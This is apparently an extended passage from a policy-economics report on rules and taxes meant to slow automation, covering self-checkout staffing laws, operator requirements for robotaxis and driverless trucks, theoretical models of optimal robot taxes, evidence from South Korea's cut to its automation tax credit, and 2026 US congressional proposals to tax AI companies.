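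Rhode Island's rule is much weaker. A grocery store needs one staffed checkout for every three self-checkout stations, and only between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. A store with six machines that already keeps two cashiers busy all day needs no extra staff. The penalties are also smaller. A first violation brings a warning, and later ones bring a daily fine equal to four hours of a clerk's top wage. If that wage is $25, a store that goes one cashier short for all twelve hours saves $300 and pays a $100 fine. The fine alone is too small to make compliance worthwhile, but the store might still comply because failing to correct a violation also breaks the state's law on deceptive trade practices.

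Most other proposals have stalled or failed:

| Place | Proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon, 2019 | At most two self-checkout machines per store | Never reached the ballot |
| California, SB 1446 (2024) | One employee for every two machines | Failed in the Assembly |
| California, SB 442 | One staffed lane whenever self-checkout is open | Pending in July 2026 |
| Connecticut and Washington, 2026 | Various restrictions | Died when the legislatures adjourned |
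| Anaheim, New York City, Massachusetts and Ohio | Various restrictions | Pending in July 2026 |
| San Francisco, October 2026 | One cashier for every three machines | Newly proposed |

Because the rules took effect on different dates and several chains have stores in cities with and without them, payroll records could show whether checkout hours rose in Costa Mesa after April compared with similar stores too far away to attract its shoppers. The city council plans to review the ordinance in 2027, according to the City of Costa Mesa's *Self-Checkout Ordinance* (2026). If stores in Rhode Island keep their machines, that would suggest that the item limit and the lawsuits closed the lanes in Long Beach, although the difference in staffing terms could also explain the different outcome.

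### Proposals for a person on board

Unlike a self-checkout attendant, who can watch several machines, an operator who must ride in a truck can watch only one. In 2023, California's legislature passed a bill to require a trained operator in every autonomous vehicle weighing 10,001 pounds or more. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and vetoed a similar bill in 2024. A third bill, Aguiar-Curry's AB 33, would require an operator in autonomous delivery vehicles. Aguiar-Curry's office (2025) described its aims as public safety and "workers' livelihoods". The Assembly passed the bill 57 to 7, but the Senate moved it to the inactive file in September 2025, and LegiScan's *CA AB33* lists no later action.

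Minneapolis came closer to adopting a staffing rule. In September 2026, some council members proposed that robotaxi companies put a human monitor in the driver's seat, citing safety and the jobs of Uber and Lyft drivers. The council passed an ordinance requiring monitors, but Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it. An override failed on October 15 by a vote of 7 to 5, according to CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*. Supporters needed a two-thirds majority and plan to try again, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026). Neighboring St. Paul decided to study the technology first.

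In 2025, Boston councilors proposed an operator requirement and a study of the effects of autonomous vehicles. There is no public sign that the council has adopted the requirement. In neighboring Cambridge, drivers' unions were still urging a council committee in October 2026 to act against Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company (Petersen, 2026, *Drivers' unions rally against Waymo*).

California does require a safety driver in heavy autonomous trucks, but only for the first stage of testing. Until April 2026, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred companies from testing or deploying autonomous vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more, even with a person at the wheel. Its new regulations let a company test heavy trucks for 500,000 miles with a safety driver and then another 500,000 without one before it applies to deploy them commercially, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous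 Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Up to 400,000 of those miles can come from other states, according to *California sets rules for driverless trucking* in the trucking magazine CCJ.

Aurora and Kodiak, two developers of autonomous trucks, received the first permits in August. The Teamsters, the truck drivers' union, had sued days earlier to have the regulations repealed. The union argues that the DMV failed to study the economic impact properly (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). No ruling appears to have been reported by December.

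### Does an operator rule work as a ban?

A rule requiring a human operator on board bans driverless service. A company may still use the driving software with an operator present, so the economic question is whether it would want to.

Suppose a taxi's human driver costs $25 an hour, while the sensors, software and remote support to replace the driver cost $10, so automation saves $15 an hour. The Minneapolis proposal set the monitor's pay at no less than the minimum wage (Rogelberg, 2026, *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles*). If a monitor costs $17 an hour, the automated taxi costs $27 an hour, or $2 more than a taxi with a human driver. A company would then run it only if passengers paid extra or the company valued the driving data.

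If the cost of the technology falls to $5 an hour, the taxi with its monitor costs $22 an hour, and automation saves money again. The rule would then no longer work as a ban. The company would replace drivers with monitors who earn less, so the number of jobs might not fall, but pay would. To prevent that, the council would have to tie the monitor's pay to a driver's, much as the commercials contract ties the replica fee to the session fee.

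In long-haul trucking, an operator requirement eliminates more than the wage saving. Federal rules let a truck driver drive for 11 hours and then require 10 hours off. At 50 miles an hour, a driverless truck covers 1,000 miles in 20 hours, not counting stops. With one operator aboard, the trip takes 30 hours if the operator counts as a driver under those rules. The requirement thus adds a full wage to t and removes one of automation's main advantages, driving without rest breaks, from b. Few companies would pay for both an operator and an automated system just to get any remaining improvement in safety or fuel use.

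Companies do pay for both the automation and a human operator while they are developing the technology. Waymo continued test drives in Minneapolis while the council debated, and it agreed to keep a trained employee at the wheel when it began testing in New York City in 2025. Those drivers are part of the cost of developing a service that Waymo expects to sell elsewhere without them. A rule requiring an operator in one city therefore acts as a ban on the commercial service there but hardly hinders testing. If every large market had such a rule, investors would have much less reason to fund the tests.

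A temporary staffing requirement costs far less than a permanent one. At 50 miles an hour, driving 500,000 miles with a safety driver takes 10,000 hours, which costs $400,000 if the driver costs $40 an hour. Ten trucks that each drive 100,000 miles a year would finish both of California's testing phases in a year. Under a permanent rule, a fleet of 1,000 such trucks would spend $80 million a year on operators. Both California's regulation and the federal train-crew rule let a company remove the person after it makes a safety case, but California's mileage requirement is much more predictable than a petition to the Federal Railroad Administration.

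### Where driverless vehicles operate

By the end of 2025, Waymo was carrying passengers without a driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, none of which required a person on board. It had no driverless service in Boston or Minneapolis, where councilors wanted to require one.

That pattern is weak evidence that operator rules keep robotaxis away, because it would probably look much the same if they didn't. The five cities get little snow, unlike Boston and Minneapolis. Councils also tend to propose restrictions when a company starts testing, before it launches a service, so a city debating them will usually have no service yet. Neither rule was in force, so at most the threat of one could have mattered, and that threat did not stop Waymo from testing in Minneapolis.

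Street layout only partly explains the pattern. Phoenix has wide, regular streets, but San Francisco is dense and hilly. Strict permit law doesn't explain it, since two of the five cities are in California, which calls its regulations the most comprehensive in the country. Robotaxi companies seem willing to go through a long permit process if they can eventually remove the driver.

Law has had a larger effect on where companies run autonomous trucks, but that law was a ban. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the industry advanced significantly in Texas and other states while California excluded heavy autonomous trucks. Aurora began driverless deliveries in Texas in 2025. Kodiak has an office in Mountain View, California, but couldn't test its trucks on nearby roads until the state lifted the ban this year.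 Within four months, it had trucks running near the office. This suggests that the ban had kept testing out of California, and the work in Texas suggests that much of it moved instead of stopping.

Texas had other attractions, including long, straight highways, heavy freight traffic and mild winters, so some of the work would have gone there anyway. Trucking Dive reported that the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association credits state regulations for the industry's expansion in the South, but the association has an interest in persuading other states to copy them. California's ban may have only moved the trucks, or it may also have slowed developers down, for instance by keeping the trucks away from the developers' engineers and California's ports. Distinguishing the two would require comparing the total number of driverless miles in the country with what it would have been without the ban.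 Nobody can observe that second figure, and one state's policy change gives little basis for estimating it.

The vetoed California bills are even harder to assess. They would have required an operator in trucks that the DMV didn't yet allow on the road, so they could have had almost no immediate effect. They would matter now, because the current regulations allow a company to remove the driver eventually. The first trucks could reach that stage in 2027 if the Teamsters' suit fails. Kodiak planned to start driverless long-haul service by the end of 2026, and its safety case was 93 percent complete in September, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026). If only California required an operator, such services would probably still run in other states and use a human driver for the California part of a trip. Cheaper trucking in those other states could still draw some freight from railroads.

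Minneapolis and St. Paul could eventually provide a much cleaner test for robotaxis, because they share weather, state law and many passengers. If Minneapolis adopts a monitor rule and St. Paul doesn't, a launch only in St. Paul would be good evidence that the rule had kept driverless taxis out of Minneapolis, though Waymo might have moved cars to St. Paul that it had meant for Minneapolis. If neither city gets a launch, the result would be ambiguous, since a company may not think St. Paul is worth serving without Minneapolis, which is larger.

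## The economic theory of taxing automation

A city that requires a monitor in every robotaxi raises the cost of automation by the monitor's wage. A tax could raise the cost by the same amount, and the city could spend the revenue on anything it liked. Economists' best-known estimates of how high such a tax should be are a few percent of a machine's price, falling over time. A newer model supports a much larger tax, tied to the wage of the worker the machine replaces.

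### The case against taxing machines

In 1971, the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved that a government with enough other taxes should not tax the goods that firms use to make other goods. Robots are such goods, so the theorem implies that the best robot tax is zero, even for a government that cares a lot about inequality.

Suppose a firm can pay a worker $100 to do a task or use a machine for $20, and the worker could earn $60 elsewhere. Automation saves the firm $80 and costs the worker $40. The government can tax the firm's owners $40 and give it to the worker, which leaves the worker no worse off and the owners $40 better off than without automation. A robot tax high enough to prevent the automation also protects the worker's income, but it eliminates that $40 gain.

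The theorem assumes that the government can tax each type of labor at its own rate. A real income tax is based on earnings rather than occupation, so it can't take more from an engineer than from a machinist when both earn $80,000. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2022) argues that this limitation justifies a temporary robot tax.

The limitation alone doesn't justify a robot tax. As Guerreiro and colleagues explain, Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1976 that taxing inputs is still wasteful if workers all do the same kind of work and differ only in how much they get done. In that case, a robot tax can't change workers' relative wages, so it reduces output without reducing inequality. The tax can therefore be justified only if robots raise some workers' pay relative to others'.

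### Wage gaps that income tax can't reach

In the model, robots replace routine workers and make non-routine workers more productive. The government wants to support routine workers but can observe only people's incomes. If it supports everyone with a low income, non-routine workers can cut their hours and collect the same support.

For example, if routine workers earn $30 an hour and non-routine workers earn $60, a non-routine worker can match a full-time routine income in 20 hours a week. Suppose a robot tax changes the two wages to $31.50 and $57. Matching the routine income would then take about 22 hours a week, which makes it a little less tempting, so the government can be a little more generous. In the simplest version of the model, a 5 percent robot tax raises the routine wage by exactly 5 percent, because competition keeps that wage equal to the cost of a robot including tax.

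Bill Gates argues for a robot tax on different grounds, partly to replace lost payroll taxes. In the model, however, automation increases total tax revenue, so the tax isn't needed to make up a shortfall.

A small tax also does little harm to the economy, because it prevents only the automation that was barely worthwhile. The firm from the first section saves 80 on each task it automates, but the cost of integrating each additional task rises by 1.6 with every further percent of tasks automated. If the firm has 100 tasks, a charge of 4 per automated task stops it from automating 2.5 of them. It would have gained an average of 2 on each, so the loss is 5. A charge of 80 stops it from automating 50 tasks with an average gain of 40, so the loss is 2,000. Because a charge 20 times as high causes a loss 400 times as large, arguments based on wage gaps tend to support small taxes.

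Guerreiro and colleagues fitted a longer-run version of the model to American wages and occupations from 1987 to 2017. In this version, workers choose a routine or non-routine occupation when they start work and can't switch later. The best robot tax was 5.1 percent of the robot's price in the decade starting in 2018, 2.2 percent in the next decade, 0.6 percent in the third, and zero from 2048.

The tax disappears because the workers it helps eventually retire. People who chose routine jobs before 2018 can't change that choice, so the government can support them without encouraging others to choose routine jobs. Generous support for future routine workers would discourage young people from learning non-routine skills, so the government in the model prefers to give them a strong incentive to learn those skills, which doesn't require a robot tax.

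The best tax on robots ends sooner when the technology improves faster. When the economists assumed that robot prices would fall as quickly as computer prices had, the best tax was 5.7 percent in the first decade, 0.2 percent in the second and zero in the third. Cheap robots widen the wage gap, but they also make it more wasteful to keep people doing routine work.

Compared with the best income tax alone, adding the robot tax brings society as a whole a modest gain, worth 0.21 percent of consumption. Some older workers in routine jobs gain as much as 2.2 percent, while older workers in non-routine jobs lose about as much.

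The plan also depends on a promise not to tax robots again, which a government would be tempted to break. By 2048, a new set of older routine workers will be unable to switch occupations, and bringing back the tax would help them. If young people expect it to return, fewer will learn non-routine skills. In a version of the model where people can't choose their skills, the best tax is higher and only gradually approaches zero.

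Uwe Thuemmel's 2018 model has three occupations instead of two and lets pay vary within each. Guerreiro and colleagues describe his numerical results as broadly consistent with theirs.

Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, reach a similar answer with fewer assumptions about how robots and people work together. An extra robot widens wage gaps. To keep everyone as well off as before, the government has to adjust income taxes in a way that leads people to work less, which costs it revenue. The robot tax charges the buyer for that lost revenue. With one simplification, the rate is the sum, across the income distribution, of

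m × (x / R) × e / (1 + e) × g.

Here m is the income tax rate on an extra dollar, x is earnings at that point in the distribution, and R is total spending on robots. The letter e measures how strongly people's working hours respond to pay, and g is the percentage by which 1 percent more robots steepens the rise in wages at that point. The economists took g from a study by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo of industrial robots in American local labor markets between 1990 and 2007. The effect on wages was very small, but total earnings were 245 times total spending on robots, so it still justifies a noticeable tax on each robot.

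The April 2022 draft puts the best tax between 3.78 and 6.42 percent. *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes 2022), MIT's news report on the published paper, gives a range of 1 to 3.7 percent. *When robots proliferate should protectionism prevail*, from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, had already reported that range for an earlier version. The difference hardly matters here because every figure is in single digits. Werning told Dizikes that people who want a steep robot tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off."

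In a simple example from Costinot and Werning, the best tax on machines falls as machines improve, even though inequality keeps rising, because each additional machine changes relative wages less than the one before. They also find that if the government cares only about the poorest person and can't change the income tax, the best tax on machines is about 126 percent. If it can also set the income tax, the best tax on machines is 5.4 percent, and nearly all of the benefit comes from reforming the income tax.

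These estimates are for factory robots, which mostly replaced people with middling or low pay. AI might instead replace well-paid programmers or lawyers. That would narrow the gap between their pay and everyone else's, so g would be negative and the formula would yield a subsidy. The wage-gap argument therefore supports taxing AI only where AI lowers the pay of people who already earn less.

### Taxes that already favor machines

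Another argument for a robot tax is that the tax system already encourages automation. Wages are subject to both income tax and payroll tax. By contrast, Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the effective US tax on income from equipment and software was about 10 percent before the 2017 tax reform and 5 percent after it. Guerreiro and colleagues calculate that those rates are equivalent to taxes of 3.8 and 1.8 percent on robot purchases.

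Suppose a worker costs a firm 100, of which 15 is payroll tax, and an untaxed machine costs 90. The firm saves 10 by automating. But the economy now uses 90 of machinery to do work that the worker would have done for 85, so the whole saving comes from avoiding tax. A tax of 15 on the machine would prevent this waste, and so would abolishing the payroll tax.

If the machine costs 20, automation makes sense with or without the payroll tax, because 20 is far below 85. Taxing the machine at the same rate as the wage (15 on 85, or about 18 percent) would add only about 3.5 to its cost, compared with the 15 that the firm would owe under Gates's proposal. Equal tax treatment is a good reason to discourage machines that are barely cheaper than people, but not machines that are far cheaper.

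Lower taxes on labor could also correct the imbalance, without raising costs for firms whose machines don't replace workers. *Automation and Taxation* (2021) cites a model fitted to US tax rates in which a tax reform raises workers' share of income.

### Workers who can't borrow

Firms may also automate too fast when the people they lay off can't borrow. Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi make this argument in a 2025 paper that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas discuss. A laid-off worker might spend a year retraining with no income and then earn as much as before. A loan would let the worker spread the loss over many years, but a worker who can't borrow has to cut spending drastically during that year. The firm has no reason to consider this hardship when it decides how fast to automate.

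Delaying some layoffs costs the firm's owners some income, but it spares workers a loss when they can least afford it. This is an argument for slowing automation while people are changing jobs, so any tax based on it should end once they have found new ones. A government could also lend to displaced workers or pay them higher unemployment benefits, which would help them without slowing automation that displaces nobody.

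### Customers lost to other firms

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas make the strongest case for a large tax. In their model, workers are also customers. A firm that lays people off keeps all the wages it saves, but those people spend less at every firm in the industry, so its competitors bear most of the lost sales.

The model produces large numbers from assumptions that look moderate. In an example with ten identical firms and the costs used above, automating a task saves 80 and integration gets steadily harder. As in the paper's illustrations, displaced workers recover 30 percent of their pay, and workers spend half of their income on the industry's products. Each automated task then reduces workers' income by 70 and the industry's sales by 35.

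The firm that automates loses only 3.5 of those sales, and its nine rivals lose the other 31.5. It therefore keeps automating until integrating the next task would cost 76.5, which happens at 48 percent of tasks. If all ten firms could make a binding agreement, they would count the full loss of 35 and stop when integrating the next task would cost 45, which happens at 28 percent of tasks.

| | Tasks automated | Profit gained per original job | Pay lost per original job |
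|---|---|---|---|
| Firms compete, no tax | 48% | 3.2 | 33.5 |
| Firms keep a binding agreement | 28% | 6.3 | 19.7 |
| Full parity, charge of 80 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Firms and workers both do better under the agreement than under competition, but each firm can gain by breaking it. A firm that breaks it and automates 48 percent of its tasks gains 3.1 per job, while its rivals lose a combined 6.2. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm does better by automating more, regardless of what the others do.

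A tax can achieve the same result as the agreement. The best tax per automated task is

λ(1 − η)w(1 − 1/N),

where λ is the share of income that workers spend on the industry's products, η is the share of pay that displaced workers recover, w is the wage, and N is the number of firms. In the example, it comes to 31.5. With two firms it would be 17.5, and a monopolist would need no tax because it bears all the lost sales itself.

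The tax should fall as displaced workers find better jobs. If they recovered 60 percent of their pay instead of 30, the tax would drop from 31.5 to 18. The government could help workers find better jobs sooner by spending the revenue on retraining. If displaced workers ended up earning more than before, firms would automate too little, and the best policy would be to subsidize automation.

The assumption that workers spend half of their pay on their own industry's products is hard to defend for a single industry such as call centers. If call center workers spent 2 percent of their pay that way, the best tax would be about 1.3. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that a model of one industry understates the problem, because layoffs in each industry also reduce spending in all the others. That is true, but the model omits the ability of a central bank to cut interest rates and a government to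 spend more when spending falls across the whole economy.

Another problem is that the paper adds up profits and wages but leaves out the benefit to buyers of lower prices. Firms produce the same amount whether people or machines do the work, so when customers have less to spend, the price falls and they get the same goods for less money. The 35 in lost sales is therefore a loss to the firms, but not to society as a whole.

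The model has no direct empirical support yet. It predicts that profits will fall across an industry as its firms lay off large numbers of people, whereas standard models predict that cheaper production raises profits. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that layoffs have not been large or fast enough to test this prediction, and that they have identified a vulnerability, not a current crisis.

### Comparing the taxes with full parity

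Full parity between a worker who costs w and a machine that costs c requires a tax of (w − c)/c on the machine's cost. If the worker costs 100 and the machine costs 20, the rate is 400 percent. If the machine's cost falls to 2, the rate is 4,900 percent, and it rises without limit as the cost approaches zero. As a share of the worker's cost, the same tax is (w − c)/w, which rises only from 80 to 98 percent in this example and can never exceed 100 percent.

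| Tax | Charge if the machine costs 20 | Share of saving removed | Charge if the machine costs 2 | Share of saving removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1% of machine cost (Guerreiro and colleagues, first decade) | 1.02 | 1.3% | 0.10 | 0.1% |
| 6.42% of machine cost (Costinot and Werning, top of main range) | 1.28 | 1.6% | 0.13 | 0.1% |
| 126% of machine cost (Costinot and Werning, extreme case) | 25 | 31% | 2.5 | 2.6% |
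| 31.5% of the wage (the ten-firm example) | 31.5 | 39% | 31.5 | 32% |
| 400% of machine cost | 80 | 100% | 8 | 8% |
| 80% of the wage | 80 | 100% | 80 | 82% |

The taxes based on wage gaps would barely affect the decision to automate a task like this one. If the machine's work improves by 10 a year, as in the first section's example, a charge of 1.02 delays automation by about five weeks. The tax of 31.5 delays it by a little over three years, and full parity delays it by eight years.

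A percentage tax on the machine's cost also weakens as the incentive to automate grows. If a worker costs 100 per task and the machine's cost falls from 20 to 2, the saving before tax rises from 80 to 98, but a 400 percent tax falls from 80 to 8. The firm's saving after tax therefore rises from 0 to 90. With a charge of 80 percent of the wage, it would rise only to 18.

A wage-linked charge also rises with pay. If the worker's cost goes up from 100 to 120 and the machine still costs 20, the wage-linked charge rises to 96 and leaves a saving of 4. The 400 percent tax stays at 80 and leaves a saving of 20.

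The drawback of a wage-linked charge is that somebody has to decide which worker the machine replaced and what that worker would have earned. Under the commercials contract, the session fee can serve as that wage. A tax office has no such figure for an AI system that drafts letters, answers customers and checks invoices, and after ten years there may be no human doing those tasks whose pay it could look up. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest using mandatory reports, payroll records and audits of what firms buy. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of possible AI taxes, Faivre and Cen (2026) warn that AI is harder to tax than physical machines because it is intangible, easy to move between countries and built into many different services.

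A percentage tax is easy to collect because it requires only an invoice. A fixed charge per token keeps its value when the price of a token drops, but the tax on a given task shrinks if newer models need fewer tokens to do it.

### What could justify full parity

Of these models, only the one about lost customers can justify a tax as high as full parity. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that firms as a group should automate nothing if each automated task costs the industry at least as much in sales as it saves. If automating a task saves 80 out of a wage of 100, and the displaced workers recover none of their pay, this condition holds only if they had spent at least 80 percent of that pay on the industry's products. If the machine costs 2, they must have spent at least 98 percent. In this model, cheaper AI therefore raises the tax needed for full parity and makes that tax harder to justify.

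The model can also produce a very high tax when a machine produces more than a person. Firms then automate partly to take customers from each other, and these gains cancel out when every firm automates. In the ten-firm example, suppose customers spend 120 for each original job. The best tax rises from 31.5 to about 52 if a machine produces 20 percent more than a person, and passes 80 if it produces a little over 50 percent more. But in the model the additional output only lowers prices and isn't counted as a benefit. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure understates what consumers gain from this output, so the result is a poor reason for such a high tax.

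A better reason for the tax is concern for workers. In the example, each automated task costs workers 70 and, before integration costs, adds 45 to the firms' combined profits. A government that values a dollar of wages as much as a dollar of profit would therefore allow no automation. If it also counts the 35 that buyers save, the best outcome is to automate only about 6 percent of tasks, which requires a tax of 66.5, or 83 percent of the cost saving from automating a task.

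That result depends heavily on the assumption that displaced workers recover only 30 percent of their pay. If they recover 80 percent, the same calculation supports automating 37.5 percent of tasks, with a tax of 19. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite evidence that displaced workers have suffered large and lasting losses, but the 30 percent figure is only an illustration. A tax close to full parity would make sense during mass layoffs if few workers recovered, and the case for it would weaken as more of them found work.

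## Automation taxes in practice and in proposed laws

Most economic models support a robot tax of only a few percent of the machine's price. South Korea came close to trying one in 2018, when it cut a tax credit for automation equipment and so raised the price for larger firms by about 2 percent. Robot installations then fell by roughly 30 percent compared with Japan, but the tax change probably explains only part of this surprisingly large drop. Members of the U.S. Congress have since proposed taxes on AI. The most detailed proposal, Greg Casar's, would start at 2 or 3 percent, which is far too low to make AI cost as much as a person.

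### The Korean tax credit

From 2002, a Korean firm that bought automation equipment could subtract part of the price from its corporate income tax, in addition to the usual depreciation. Holtmann, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax*, studied what happened when the government made the credit less generous. A later version of their study is the first chapter of a dissertation by one of them, Braun (2026), in *Essays on the real Effects of Taxation*, which gives these rates:

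| Size of firm | Credit until 2017 | Credit from 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 7% | 7% |
| Medium | 5% | 3% |
| Large | 3% | 1% |

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that opposes robot taxes, wrongly describes the cut as going from 7 to 3 percent for large firms. Only small firms got 7 percent, and they kept it. *Don't tax the robot*, a Korea Times opinion article that ITIF's president co-wrote, gives the right figures.

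A medium-sized firm that spent $100,000 on equipment got back $3,000 instead of $5,000, so its net cost rose from $95,000 to $97,000. The average Korean-made robot cost about $22,000, so the loss was about $440 per robot.

The economists compared robot installations in each Korean industry with those in the same Japanese industry from 2014 to 2021. Installations in the two countries followed similar trends until the reform. Afterward, Korean installations fell relative to Japan's, by 28 percent according to the chapter's introduction and 30.2 percent according to its results. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from a fall of about 3 percent to one of about 50 percent, so the true effect could be modest. When the economists measured the change in robots rather than percentages, they found a fall of 547 per industry per year, which was not statistically significant.

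Within Korea, installations fell most in the industries where the largest share of firms had lost part of the credit. After adjusting for earlier differences, installations in those industries ended up about 76 percent lower than in the industries with the smallest share.

### Why the measured effect is so large

A small charge should stop only the purchases that were barely worthwhile. The cut alone could explain a 30 percent fall only if nearly a third of the robots were worth at most about 2 percent more than their price. Korea may have had unusually many such robots because it had subsidized robots for years and used more per worker than any other country. In 2021 it had 1,000 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, compared with a world average of 141. Firms can also keep an old robot running for another year, so a small charge can cause a large temporary fall in purchases.

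Other research has also found strong responses to small tax changes. Braun cites a study by Eichfelder and colleagues in which investment fell 17 to 20 percent after a government stopped letting firms immediately deduct 40 percent of an asset's price. On Braun's assumptions about tax and interest rates, that deduction is worth about $1,800 on a $100,000 machine, slightly less than the $2,000 that Korean firms lost. A 20 percent fall in Korea would therefore be in line with earlier evidence, and 30 percent is high but not absurd.

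The two-point tax change alone is unlikely to explain the 76 percent difference, and industry cycles probably contributed. Electronics makers and carmakers use the most robots, and a slump in memory-chip prices hit Korea's electronics companies in late 2018 and 2019. The comparison with Japan doesn't fully account for the slump, because it removes only changes that an industry went through in both countries, and Korea depends far more on memory chips. The comparison within Korea can't separate the effect of the reform from a bad year for industries dominated by large firms.

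The timing also suggests that something else was already reducing demand before the credit was cut. Braun's chart shows Korean robot installations starting to fall in 2017, when the government had announced the cut but firms could still claim the old credit. Firms that wanted the old credit should have bought robots early, which would have raised installations that year.

Japan is the only comparison country, and its robot installations are volatile. It also had a tax credit that encouraged robot purchases, so any change in that credit would have affected the gap between the two countries.

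Finally, the Korean government changed several policies at once. It reduced research credits for large firms, raised taxes on major shareholders and cut a separate credit for safety equipment by the same two points. Braun mentions that larger firms may have reduced investment because they expected a less friendly government. If so, the same cut would have a smaller effect without the other changes.

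The evidence that the cut reduced robot purchases is reasonably good, since both comparisons suggest this effect and standard theory predicts it. But the evidence doesn't show that every 2 percent tax on robots would reduce purchases by 30 percent.

### Jobs and other investment

The economists compared affected firms with similar firms that kept the full credit. Their data didn't record robot purchases, so they used investment in all fixed assets. Affected firms invested less than the other firms each year, by the equivalent of nearly 3 percent of their total assets. That is a very large effect, as the average firm in the sample invested only about 6 percent of its assets. Even if all of that investment had gone into automation, the lost credit would have been only 0.12 percent of assets.

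The fall came entirely from firms that the economists classified as short of money, based on their size and age. These firms cut investment by 5 percent of assets or more and hired no additional workers. Braun suggests that the smaller credit left them with less cash, but the credit they lost was a tiny fraction of the investment they cut. The broader policy change, or some other trouble at younger and smaller firms, seems likelier to explain most of the fall.

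Firms with easier access to money didn't reduce total investment. They employed about 4 percent more people than comparable firms, but their total spending on staff didn't rise significantly, which suggests the new employees earned relatively little. Their sales and profits also increased. Braun concludes that the credit had led these firms to buy too many robots, and that they then moved the money to better uses.

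The data don't fully support this conclusion. Nobody observed these firms buying fewer robots, and a firm whose sales are growing for any other reason will also hire people. The economists tried to link the gains directly to changes in investment, but the reform had almost no measurable effect on these firms' investment, so that test can't establish a cause. A rise of about 17 percent in operating profit is also hard to attribute to the loss of a 2 percent subsidy.

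Employment rose by 2 percent across all affected firms, a change statistically indistinguishable from zero. According to the abstract of the 2025 version, affected firms increased employment, but the 2026 results support this only for firms with easier access to money. The firm-level sample leaves out companies in years when their operating profit exceeded about $230 million, so it provides little evidence about Korea's biggest manufacturers.

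Kang, Lee and Quach (2024) studied the same reform and also found that firms adopted fewer robots. According to Braun's summary, employment rose by about 3.8 percent and earnings per worker fell among firms with yearly revenue of 50 to 200 billion won (roughly $40 million to $150 million). The agreement on employment is encouraging because the studies use different comparisons. Kang, Lee and Quach mostly compare firms on either side of revenue limits, while treatment in Braun's sample often depends on whether a firm belongs to a larger group. But both studies cover the same country and years, so a shock to larger Korean firms could bias both results.

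Neither study establishes whether the automation moved to other firms or countries. A large manufacturer could buy parts from a small supplier that still got 7 percent back on its robots, or install the robots in a foreign plant. If the work shifted to small suppliers, the affected firms would appear to have given up automation that was still happening in Korea. A shift abroad would reduce Korean installations without reducing the world total.

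### Japan's experience with a subsidy

Japan instead lowered the cost of robots and other productivity-enhancing equipment with a tax credit. *Robots on Sale* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2024) combined the eligibility rules with new data on which firms had robots, and found that eligible firms adopted more of them. This supports the Korean result that firms respond to the tax treatment of robots.

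The employment results seem to conflict. In Japan, firms that adopted robots had more workers one to three years later, and more sales. In Korea, some of the firms that lost part of a robot subsidy hired more people. One possible reason is that firms tend to buy robots when they expect to grow, so the Japanese adopters might have hired people anyway. The adopters may also have taken customers from firms without robots, which could then have cut jobs. Another possibility is that additional robots replaced workers in Korea, which was already heavily automated, but helped firms expand in Japan.

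Subsidized firms in Finland, by contrast, used new technology to make new kinds of products rather than to replace workers, according to a study by Hirvonen and colleagues that Braun cites. A tax on all such equipment would therefore discourage firms from buying some machines that don't replace workers.

South Korean President Lee Jae Myung has proposed a charge on AI and robots to preserve people's purchasing power. The Korea Times article argues for restoring the equipment credit and raising it to 10 percent for all firms, because Korea's working-age population is shrinking. Braun instead recommends taxing all technologies alike, and sees little need for a robot tax unless automation starts to displace workers on a large scale.

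### From a robot tax to a tax on AI companies

In October 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders released a report by the Democratic minority staff of the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions. It warned that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years, and recommended a robot tax on large corporations to help displaced workers. The forecast came partly from asking ChatGPT to model job losses, according to *Senator Sanders’ AI Report Ignores the Data on AI and Inequality* (Rinehart, 2025), a critique from the American Enterprise Institute.

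Sanders said he would introduce a robot tax bill, though "not tomorrow," according to the Washington Examiner's *Sanders plans ‘robot tax’ legislation to save jobs from AI* (2025). He had not set out the details. Republican Senator Josh Hawley was open to discussing the idea, but Senator Lindsey Graham expected it to be "dead on arrival."

Sanders doesn't appear to have introduced a robot tax since then. His June 2026 bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would instead tax "systemically important AI activity." OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would pay a one-time tax of 50 percent in stock, and the public would own the shares through a fund. The amount owed doesn't depend on how many tasks firms automate afterward, so t is zero in the adoption condition, and a customer would face the same choice between a worker and an AI system as before.

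Casar introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* in the U.S. Congress on August 6, 2026. The bill is closer to a robot tax because the amount owed grows with the use of AI.

| Proposal | Base and rate | Who pays | Use of the money | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's robot tax | Not specified | Large corporations that replace workers | Help for displaced workers | Apparently no bill |
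| Sanders's AI fund, S. 4825 | One-time 50%, in stock | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | Public ownership and payments to Americans | Referred to the Senate Finance Committee in June; no vote reported |
| Casar's AI tax, H.R. 10044 | The higher of 2% of token value and 3% of AI revenue, rising with unemployment | Large AI companies, and some firms that run open-weight models | Public-interest jobs | Referred to two House committees in August; no vote reported |

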